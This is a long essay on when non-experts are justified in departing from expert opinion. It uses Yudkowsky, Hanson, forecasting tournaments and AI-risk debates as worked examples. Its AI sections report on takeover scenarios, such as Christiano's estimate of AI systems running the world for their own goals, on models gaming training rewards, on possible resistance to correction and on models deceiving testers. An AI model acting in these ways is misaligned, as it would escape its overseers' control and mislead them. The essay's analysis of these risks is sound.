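Yudkowsky advises people to be selective about where they try to improve on experts. He expects a person to make at most a couple of large improvements on civilization's knowledge in a lifetime. He thinks a few people might make as many as ten, but considers anyone who claims more than ten a crackpot. He compares finding such improvements to computer security, where professionals search a large system for the rare line of code they can exploit rather than choosing 20 lines and resolving to break them. He says he almost never sees scholarship he could improve on, apart from a few academic subfields that are the equivalent of unusually bad code.

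Outsiders can apply this test easily, since they only have to count someone's claims. But it catches only prolific crackpots, so a person with a single theory that overturns all of physics would pass.

Yudkowsky's diet drink was a narrow departure in this sense. He changed the recipe but took everything he believed about each nutrient from other people's research, so he had no nutrition theory of his own to defend when the drink failed.

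In *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, Hanson limits his dissent differently. He says he accepts the specific data and theory of every field that thousands of people have studied for decades. He departs from experts only where they set that knowledge aside and follow "vibes", his word for beliefs people hold because of how they feel and whom they associate them with. For example, most experts close to the subject think medicine does a great deal for health, but Hanson thinks the best theory and evidence contradict this. He thinks simply adopting unpopular vibes is a worse policy than adopting popular ones.

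The rule is sensible, but someone still has to decide which evidence is best, and that can be as hard as the original question. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a blog post by a former sympathiser, describes giving Hanson's view of medicine significant credence until Scott Alexander published a reply. The blogger would now bet 9 to 1 against Hanson, citing randomised trials and better survival from almost all diseases. Some readers objected that Alexander had misrepresented Hanson. Much of the confusion was over how far Hanson was departing from consensus. Many people seem to have taken from his writing that medicine doesn't work, which is a stronger claim than that spending more on it often adds little.

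Narrow claims easily broaden in this way. One reader of the post described proposing a specific technical correction to a model, but listeners kept moving towards the simpler view that all the experts were idiots. The post argues that contrarian views spread because they are interesting, whether or not they are true, while few people read the careful literature reviews that support the standard view. Its examples are all cases that the blogger remembers looking into, so they don't show how often contrarians are wrong. Another reader pointed out that any such list is biased, because contrarians who are both right and persuasive win people over, and their views then stop being contrarian.

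### A general talent for being right

Sweeping critics need to identify a common cause for the experts' errors and also explain why one person would be right about so many different things. Yudkowsky suggested an explanation in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He guessed that people who hold one contrarian view are more likely to hold others. For example, someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely to believe in homeopathy. Among these people, he expected to find a smaller cluster who had reached their contrarian views by reasoning well, and who would therefore tend to be right when they disagreed with experts on unrelated subjects too.

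He proposed finding them by polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of contrarian views. Three views he considered certain would serve as anchors: atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality), and the rejection of philosophical zombies (imagined beings physically identical to us but without consciousness). If people who agreed with him on all three were also much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more deeply. He knew of no such survey, and he thought methods like this should add to the study of the arguments, not replace it.

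Many-worlds drew the most criticism. One reader asked how anyone who couldn't follow the mathematics could treat many-worlds as certain when physicists who could follow it disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that an anchor has to be true but doesn't have to be easy, and that respondents could reach the right answer by doing the mathematics or by choosing the right physicists to trust. But whoever designs the poll still has to know which physicists are right. Experiments offer little help, because the main interpretations make the same predictions. Alexander defended Yudkowsky against a later critic in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, but thought the complaint about many-worlds was potentially the strongest of the four he answered.

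Another reader defended Yudkowsky by narrowing his claim. Some physicists reject many-worlds because it adds so much to the universe. Yudkowsky thinks they are misapplying Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler theories are more likely to be true, because simplicity should be judged by a theory's laws. Physicists have no special training in this kind of question about inference, so an outsider could well be right about it. But being right would remove only one objection to many-worlds. To be certain of the interpretation, you would also have to rule out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of.

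The anchors may also pick out members of a social group rather than good reasoners. Suppose one contrarian in ten reasons well and is right about 70% of their contrarian views, while the others are right about 5%. A random contrarian view then has an 11.5% chance of being right. Suppose also that 60% of the good reasoners agree with all three anchors. If only 5% of the others do, a contrarian who passes has a 57% chance of being a good reasoner, and their next contrarian view has a 42% chance of being right. But if half of the others pass because they picked up the same opinions from the same blogs, that 42% falls to 13%. Publishing the list makes this worse, as a reader warned at the time, because people who want to look rational then know which answers to give.

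One of Yudkowsky's examples suggests that such a talent, if it exists, may cover only some subjects. He named four writers who got his attention by complaining that a field had ignored its own evidence. According to a later comment, one of them, who writes about finance, announced in 2016 that he had become a Christian and didn't believe in evolution by natural selection. He would fail the poll but could still be right about finance. A more useful proposal from the comments was to replace the anchors with 50 contrarian predictions for the coming year. Events would then determine the right answers, so nobody would have to trust the person who wrote the poll.

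### Siding with some of the experts

The narrowest departure is to side with a minority of the experts. You keep everything that both sides accept, and people who know the field have already looked for mistakes in the view you are adopting. Yudkowsky thinks this takes far less work than making an original contribution. When he became confident that the Bank of Japan had the wrong policy, he was siding with Scott Sumner, whose position many other economists shared, and had not devised a better policy himself. Before choosing a side, he tried to follow the arguments and watched for a while to see whose short-term predictions came true.

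The size of the minority matters a great deal. As a rough starting point, we can treat the share of experts who hold a view as the chance that it is right. Suppose you then find evidence that is twice as likely if the minority is right as if it is wrong, such as a run of successful predictions. If 30% of experts hold the minority view, the odds that it is right rise from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a 46% chance. If only 5% hold it, the same evidence raises the chance to about 10%. Almost any view has some qualified supporter, so having one expert on your side is little protection against error.

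Hanson's objection, that an outsider who picks a side must judge better than the experts on the losing side, applies even here. Those experts have heard the winning arguments and not accepted them. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, he says the outsider needs "meta-rationality", which means trying to be accurate and understanding what a disagreement implies about your own reliability. Yudkowsky points out that in many laboratory tests about 10% of undergraduates don't show a given bias, and he thinks that with practice he can match them on overconfidence. But many of the disputing experts might match them too. Yudkowsky also admits that many people who look for correct contrarians end up trusting faith healers over conventional medicine.

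An outsider may have the advantage of not having spent a career defending either side. Scholars rarely give up their original theories even when they work on joint projects with their opponents, so having no theory to defend could sometimes make up for knowing less. But outsiders have loyalties of their own, and the objection gets stronger as they become more confident. An outsider who moves from 30% to 46% only has to be right about one piece of evidence, while one who moves to 95% thinks they have settled a question that still divides the people who know most about it.

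### Where machine-learning knowledge runs out

None of the three AI claims requires an outsider to reject an established result in machine learning.

| Claim | What researchers have established | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | AI has improved quickly, especially at tasks with answers that someone can check | Whether open-ended work will follow, and how soon |
| Control | Training rewards high scores, and models sometimes get them in ways their developers did not intend | Whether more capable systems will resist correction |
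| Catastrophe | Very little | How much harm an uncontrolled system could do, and how well companies and governments would respond |

The control claim starts from a premise most researchers accept, and the catastrophe claim is largely about matters outside their field. A worried outsider would depart sweepingly from expert opinion only by adding a further claim, such as that researchers don't understand their own systems at all or that everyone who is less worried has sold out. Some dismissals of AI risk are also sweeping. Anyone who now says that AI systems can't do serious intellectual work disagrees with both the worried experts and their main critics.

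By 2026, both sides of the dispute had prominent experts, so an outsider who worries about AI is mostly choosing between them.

### Hinton and Christiano

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and that people trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers the risk "something like a coin flip".

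The argument behind this starts with Hinton's claim, reported by the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things. Developers train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to give answers people like but doesn't ensure that it pursues the goals the developers intended. Hinton also notes that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Christiano adds that AI is doing a growing share of AI development, so capabilities could soon rise very fast. He told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

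In the same interview, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. If only a superintelligent system could take over, the full-speed figures imply a more than 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year.

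Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This seems to have affected the dates he predicts more than his reasoning. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

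### Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations adopt those products, and each stage has its own speed limits. They think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies, and they expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. They reject the idea that AI will suddenly leap to superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

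Their position has developed since then. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He added, "We're not AI skeptics". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, with more attention to society's ability to withstand harm when alignment fails.

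*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. The point about slow adoption also mostly doesn't apply to Christiano's argument. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control, even if no hospital or law firm had adopted it. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to expect gradual effects on jobs than to expect AI companies to keep control of their own systems.

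The dispute is largely about whether AI can automate AI research, and each side has evidence from a different kind of task. The mathematical proofs fit Christiano's expectation of rapid progress, but they don't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, who already accept that AI does well on tasks with checkable answers. The rejected papers count against imminent self-improvement, but they come from a first round of tests, which the team plans to repeat with better models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the exception Narayanan allows for will be much closer. An outsider can follow those results without judging the whole dispute.

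Other experts fall between these positions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

Outsiders don't have to adopt all of one side's beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that it is hard to find a middle ground between their worldview and a scenario of very rapid progress. But someone can expect AI to change most jobs slowly and still think that companies may lose control of their most advanced systems. Agreeing with Hinton that nobody knows how to control superintelligence is a narrow departure, if it is one at all. Adopting Christiano's estimate of even odds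 within three years is a much larger departure. Christiano admits that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms now.

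## Weighing a personal record of being right against experts

People who have disagreed with experts and turned out to be right often expect more trust the next time. That is reasonable, because past accuracy is one of the few signs of good judgment that outsiders can check. But most people keep no record of their disagreements and remember the ones they were right about, so a claimed record has to meet some conditions before it counts for much.

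### What a usable record contains

Each claim needs a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true, written down before the result. The rule is harder to write than it sounds. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she assumed she had been wrong, but when she checked, the result was more ambiguous. She then reviewed all ten of her qualitative predictions, including the ones that had gone badly.

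The record has to include every miss, and it should count linked correct predictions as one. Someone who predicts a housing crash and the bank failures and job losses that follow from it has mostly been right about one thing.

The record should also include the experts' forecasts, because you can be right about the direction of their error and still be less accurate than they are. Suppose the experts give each of ten events a 10% chance, you give each a 60% chance, and three of them happen. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Your average is 0.30 and the experts' is 0.25. You were right that their forecast was too low, but it was off by 20 percentage points and yours was off by 30.

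Finally, the past claims should be close in subject to the new one. For example, finding a better shampoo than your dermatologist did is almost no evidence that you can predict interest rates.

Superforecasters come closer to meeting these conditions than most people who claim good judgment. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of them earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The group stayed accurate over several years, which suggests that its success wasn't just luck. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics, so the record is strongest there.

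### Three wins in four, and three in twenty

An invented example shows how much a record can prove. Suppose 2% of contrarians are skilled, and 40% of their contrarian claims are right. The other 98% are right 5% of the time. You meet a contrarian who has made four independent claims and been right about three. The odds that this person is skilled are

(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.4³ × 0.6) / (0.05³ × 0.95) ≈ 6.6 to 1,

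or a probability of about 87%. The chance that the next claim is right is then 0.87 × 40% + 0.13 × 5%, or about 35%. You can be fairly sure that you have found one of the rare skilled contrarians and still expect the next claim to be wrong.

| Record | Chance the person is skilled | Chance the next claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 2% | 6% |
| Three wins in four tries | 87% | 35% |
| The same, but the three wins were really one | 9% | 8% |
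| Three wins in twenty tries | 0.4% | 5% |

A person with three wins in twenty tries looks less skilled than someone with no record. But a contrarian who mentions only one of the seventeen misses will seem to have three wins in four. If you can't find out how many claims a person has made, you can learn very little from the number of wins.

The same problem arises when you hear only about successful people. *In defence of epistemic modesty* credits the philosopher Will MacAskill with the point that many people in any sample of accurate contrarians may be lucky rather than skilled. If 1,000 of these invented contrarians make twenty claims each, about 94 will have at least three wins, and roughly 74 of those will be unskilled.

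The results also depend on how rare skill is. If only one contrarian in 500 is skilled, someone who has been right three times in four has about a 39% chance of being skilled, and their next claim has a 19% chance of being right. Nobody knows the real proportion, which is a good reason not to be too impressed by a short run of successes.

### Backing ideas like a venture capitalist

Lewis thinks the people with the best reputations for being correct contrarians are at best like venture capitalists. Their bold guesses do better than chance, but most still fail and a few are big wins. He also criticizes them for taking radical positions where there is no good account of why the experts would be wrong. He names nobody and gives no count, so this is his impression of the people he has watched.

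The comparison is useful because a venture capitalist can do very well while being wrong most of the time. A fund that puts £1 million into each of twenty companies can lose everything on seventeen and still double its money if the other three return £40 million between them. Similarly, an idea with a 35% chance of being right can be worth a month's work if success would be valuable enough and failure would waste only that month. But it would be foolish to refuse a standard cancer treatment because of an idea with the same odds.

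Lewis therefore advises successful contrarians to look further into their idea, but to rely on the consensus until they have found something. Everyone else should become less confident in the consensus when a good contrarian attacks it, without switching sides. In the invented example, confidence that the contrarian is wrong would fall from 94% to 65%.

A good record can still make a contrarian claim more likely than not when there is other evidence. If the skilled contrarian with a 35% chance of being right also produces a result that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the chance rises to about 52%. But the result has to be new evidence, not one of the contrarian's original reasons for the claim.

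### Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's predictions

In 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and many people who respected him were frightened. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel took the risk seriously and recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He argued only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He listed five earlier beliefs as evidence:

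| When | What Yudkowsky believed | Garfinkel's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power could suddenly create an AI that transforms the world | Overconfident, and very likely wrong |
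| Early 2010s | The arguments then available justified roughly a 50% chance of doom | Overconfident |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice gave strong support to fears about AI | Overconfident, if later criticisms are right |

The 2008 belief comes from a debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week after the breakthrough. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, a view that much better fits how AI has developed since. Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken such mistakes into account.

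Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would surely leave a better impression. He later explained that he had read many old documents, formed a view of Yudkowsky's record, and chosen the examples that came to mind first. He also conceded that he had done too little in the post to defend its conclusion about how much to defer, and said he might drop the example about rational choice.

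Some readers objected that anyone could make a similar list about any thinker who makes bold claims. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People with cleaner records have often avoided saying anything bold. Many people in effective altruism had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo thought this was better evidence about Yudkowsky than anything on the list. It is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, though, because they may have been partly deferring to him.

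The invented example supports the complaint about selection. Almost everyone who makes twenty bold claims, skilled or not, will have at least three misses, so three misses picked out by a critic barely change the probability that the person is skilled. But they can be good evidence of overconfidence, because people who are nearly certain should almost never be wrong. Garfinkel found clear cases where Yudkowsky had been nearly certain and wrong.

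Other readers questioned whether the oldest examples were relevant. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999, and one commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few young people decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then spend years of their career on it. He also noted that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. His examples are closer in subject to the current claim than most track records are. But the five misses are not independent, because several of them reflect a single belief that technology will leap forward suddenly.

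Ngo also suspected that Yudkowsky reports his impressions while many other researchers report all-things-considered beliefs. If so, comparing their published numbers makes Yudkowsky look less well calibrated than he is and favors people who mostly repeat what others think. That possibility is a reason to check which kind of probability each person was giving, though it doesn't excuse the dated predictions that failed.

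Ngo would give Yudkowsky's general view of the problem a lot of weight after correcting for his overconfidence. Garfinkel disputed that Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight, but not that he is unusually innovative. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, and would accept his claim that "we're probably doomed" but not a 99% chance of it.

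Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to study his arguments but a poor reason to adopt his probabilities, and the exact probability can matter a great deal. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it saves it in half of cases. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used this comparison to argue that people who decide how to spend money can't just ask which ideas to take seriously.

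### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided the problem of hand-picked examples by asking everyone the same questions in advance. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

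The two groups disagreed most about AI, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported. The median answers for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI figures differ by a factor of about eight. Differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suggested that the experts who joined were unusually open to strange ideas.

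Four months of discussion changed few minds. Some participants blamed the format, including one who often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by then. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when results are unlikely to embarrass them. But anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable AI would also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later.

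By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the 3rd percentile of a normal distribution.

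The medians of the participants' forecasts were roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended each existing trend. Anyone who claims to have outpredicted the experts should therefore also check whether they outpredicted a simple extension of the trend.

Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, but not on AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that the experts had expected AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2030, five years later than it did.

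If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly. If we count them as a single result of average strength, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. That still favours the experts, but not by enough to justify ignoring superforecasters on AI.

Experts may also have learned faster from their mistakes than superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both expected too little progress at first. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

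Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term existential risks the institute looked at. But this is a weak test of judgment about AI, since only a few of the questions were about AI and many concerned energy or weapons. A correlation is also hard to detect if participants differ little in skill. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

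Participants who did best on one other measure, predicting other people's forecasts, thought catastrophe and extinction less likely. But knowing what others believe is different from knowing what will happen, and people with typical views may find others' views easier to guess.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has scored more recent predictions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

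Todd included his own forecasts. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
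| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

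Todd reported unflattering results, so his account deserves more trust than a list of successes would. He counts three of his panel forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow. He also predicted that revenue for leading AI companies would total $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may have been too optimistic. He says he set many early forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but AI stayed on the faster one. He thinks he corrected this by the end of 2025.

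But "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different set of forecasts, and the median was very close on some tests. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The biggest miss was on a hacking test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The larger errors were underestimates here too, but these forecasters would have had little reason to think they had misunderstood the pace of AI.

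The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, shows how much a score can depend on the way predictions are grouped. It described AI progressing from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had reached 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories, and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. They preferred the lower figure, which a preliminary update in July raised to about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, although it overestimated the speed of progress.

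Most of these results are connected. Scores, task lengths and revenue all rose because AI systems improved quickly, so people who expected fast progress have perhaps one or two major successes rather than ten. They also differed in what they got right. Todd correctly agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have a large effect on total output or employment by now. These successes support the claim that AI will soon be very capable more strongly than the claim that it will soon replace most workers.

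### From timing to control and catastrophe

If someone has predicted AI progress well, that is a reason to give extra weight to their next forecast of its timing, especially against people who repeatedly expected too little progress. How much their record should count on questions about control and catastrophe depends on how much of the same skill those questions require.

Suppose the invented contrarian's four claims, three of which were right, were all about the pace of AI. If one in five people skilled at timing is also skilled at judging catastrophe, and nobody else is, there is about a 17% chance that this contrarian is skilled at judging catastrophe. A contrarian claim from them about catastrophe would then have an 11% chance of being right, compared with 35% for a new claim about timing. The one-in-five figure is a guess. The tournament provides no evidence for a higher figure, but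 too few of its AI questions have been answered to rule one out.

Some accurate forecasters worry more about AI than most superforecasters do. A reader of the tournament announcement noted that several forecasters and groups that Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his prediction contests gave higher estimates of AI risk. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that its members belonged to overlapping communities.

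Timing can affect catastrophe estimates in a sounder way. If faster progress makes a disaster more likely, evidence of faster progress should raise your estimate, whoever predicted it. When the institute's standing panel assumed rapid rather than slow progress, its median estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 10%. Someone who accepted those figures and became certain of rapid progress would estimate 10%. To go much higher, they would need a separate argument that rapid progress is more dangerous than the panel thinks, and having been right about benchmarks doesn't provide one.

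The same limit applies to superforecasters' mistakes. Their low scores on AI progress are a good reason to distrust their AI timelines, but a weaker reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction risk. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project already expected very capable AI this century and still thought it very unlikely to destroy humanity. If the sceptics are wrong, they are probably wrong about what such AI would do.

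On control, a usable record would consist of predictions about how AI systems behave, such as how often a new model will deceive its testers or whether a particular kind of training will stop the deception. Warning about the problem early is some evidence of insight, as Ngo argued about Yudkowsky, but a general warning can't be scored because it gives no date or frequency. A researcher who expected AI to improve slowly could easily have the better record on these questions.

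Researchers may soon be able to measure how well forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how this performance declines on less familiar ones. Researchers can put thousands of questions to an AI forecaster, far more than any person would answer. But they can score only the forecasts whose outcomes are known, so even an excellent AI forecaster will have no record on human extinction.

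## Predicting where expert opinion will move

Some dissenters expect the experts who disagree with them today to agree with them later. If that prediction is right, the dissenters can depart from the experts' current view without claiming to be better judges. Suppose you would defer to whatever the experts believe in three years, because they will have seen more evidence by then. If you can predict now what they will believe, you have no reason to wait.

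The argument relies on a rule of probability. Your probability for a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. If H is the claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

The left side is what you believe now, and the two conditional probabilities are what you would believe if you learned that E was true or that it was false. If you plan to adopt the experts' later view, you can put your forecast of that view on the right side.

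Suppose experts give a claim a 5% chance today, and you think that in three years they are equally likely to say 15% or still 5%. Your estimate now should be the average of those two figures, 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10%.

But the experts should follow the same rule, and in this example they can't be. To balance an even chance of rising to 15%, they would need an even chance of falling to −5%, which is impossible. Someone at 5% can allow at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 15%, and only if they would otherwise drop to zero. Your forecast therefore implies that the experts have missed something about their own future beliefs. They may not have seen some evidence yet, may react to evidence too slowly, or may have given a number without much thought. If you can't say which, that is a reason to doubt the forecast.

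### Carlsmith on getting worried in advance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that people became much more worried about AI when an impressive new model came out, even if they had expected AI to improve. He thought they should have been more worried beforehand.

Under the rule, you can still predict which way your mind will change. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one percentage point, and a 1% chance of falling to zero balances that gain.

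The rule does limit how likely a large change can be. You should never give more than a 1 in x chance that your probability will grow x times larger. If you are at 1% and think you have a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone contributes 2 percentage points to the average, which is already more than your current 1%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. Someone who shared the superforecasters' figure should have given at most about a 13% chance of ever agreeing with the experts. The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

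Carlsmith broke the rule himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% chance implies if he actually faced machines that outdid people at science and strategy, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

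A later opinion isn't always better. People who are afraid of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self's view of AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgment call. He adds that if he would accept his future self's fear, he must also accept his relief.

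An example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace shows how worry can rise predictably without anyone having made a mistake. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall there would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. You therefore have an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You can predict that rise with some confidence, but 8% is still the right figure now.

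Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and has a small chance of being fatal, should expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But if their estimate of the danger jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears, either they have learned something else or their first estimate was wrong. So a prediction that experts will become more worried about AI also needs to include how much more worried they will become, and how likely they are to become less worried instead.

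### What the experts would think, and what you would think

In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis applies the idea to people who think they have evidence the experts lack, saying they should believe what they predict the experts would believe after seeing it, with a discount because people tend to overrate their own evidence. Suppose the experts give a claim a 10% probability, and you think your evidence has a 30% chance of moving them to 50% and would otherwise not change their view. You should then give the claim 22%. This partly answers the complaint that modest people are slow to accept discoveries, since they can change their minds as soon as they see that the experts will.

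Lewis's advice to check whether people tend to move from one group's view to the other's works similarly. If members of one group keep changing their minds after talking to the other, you can predict that the rest would too.

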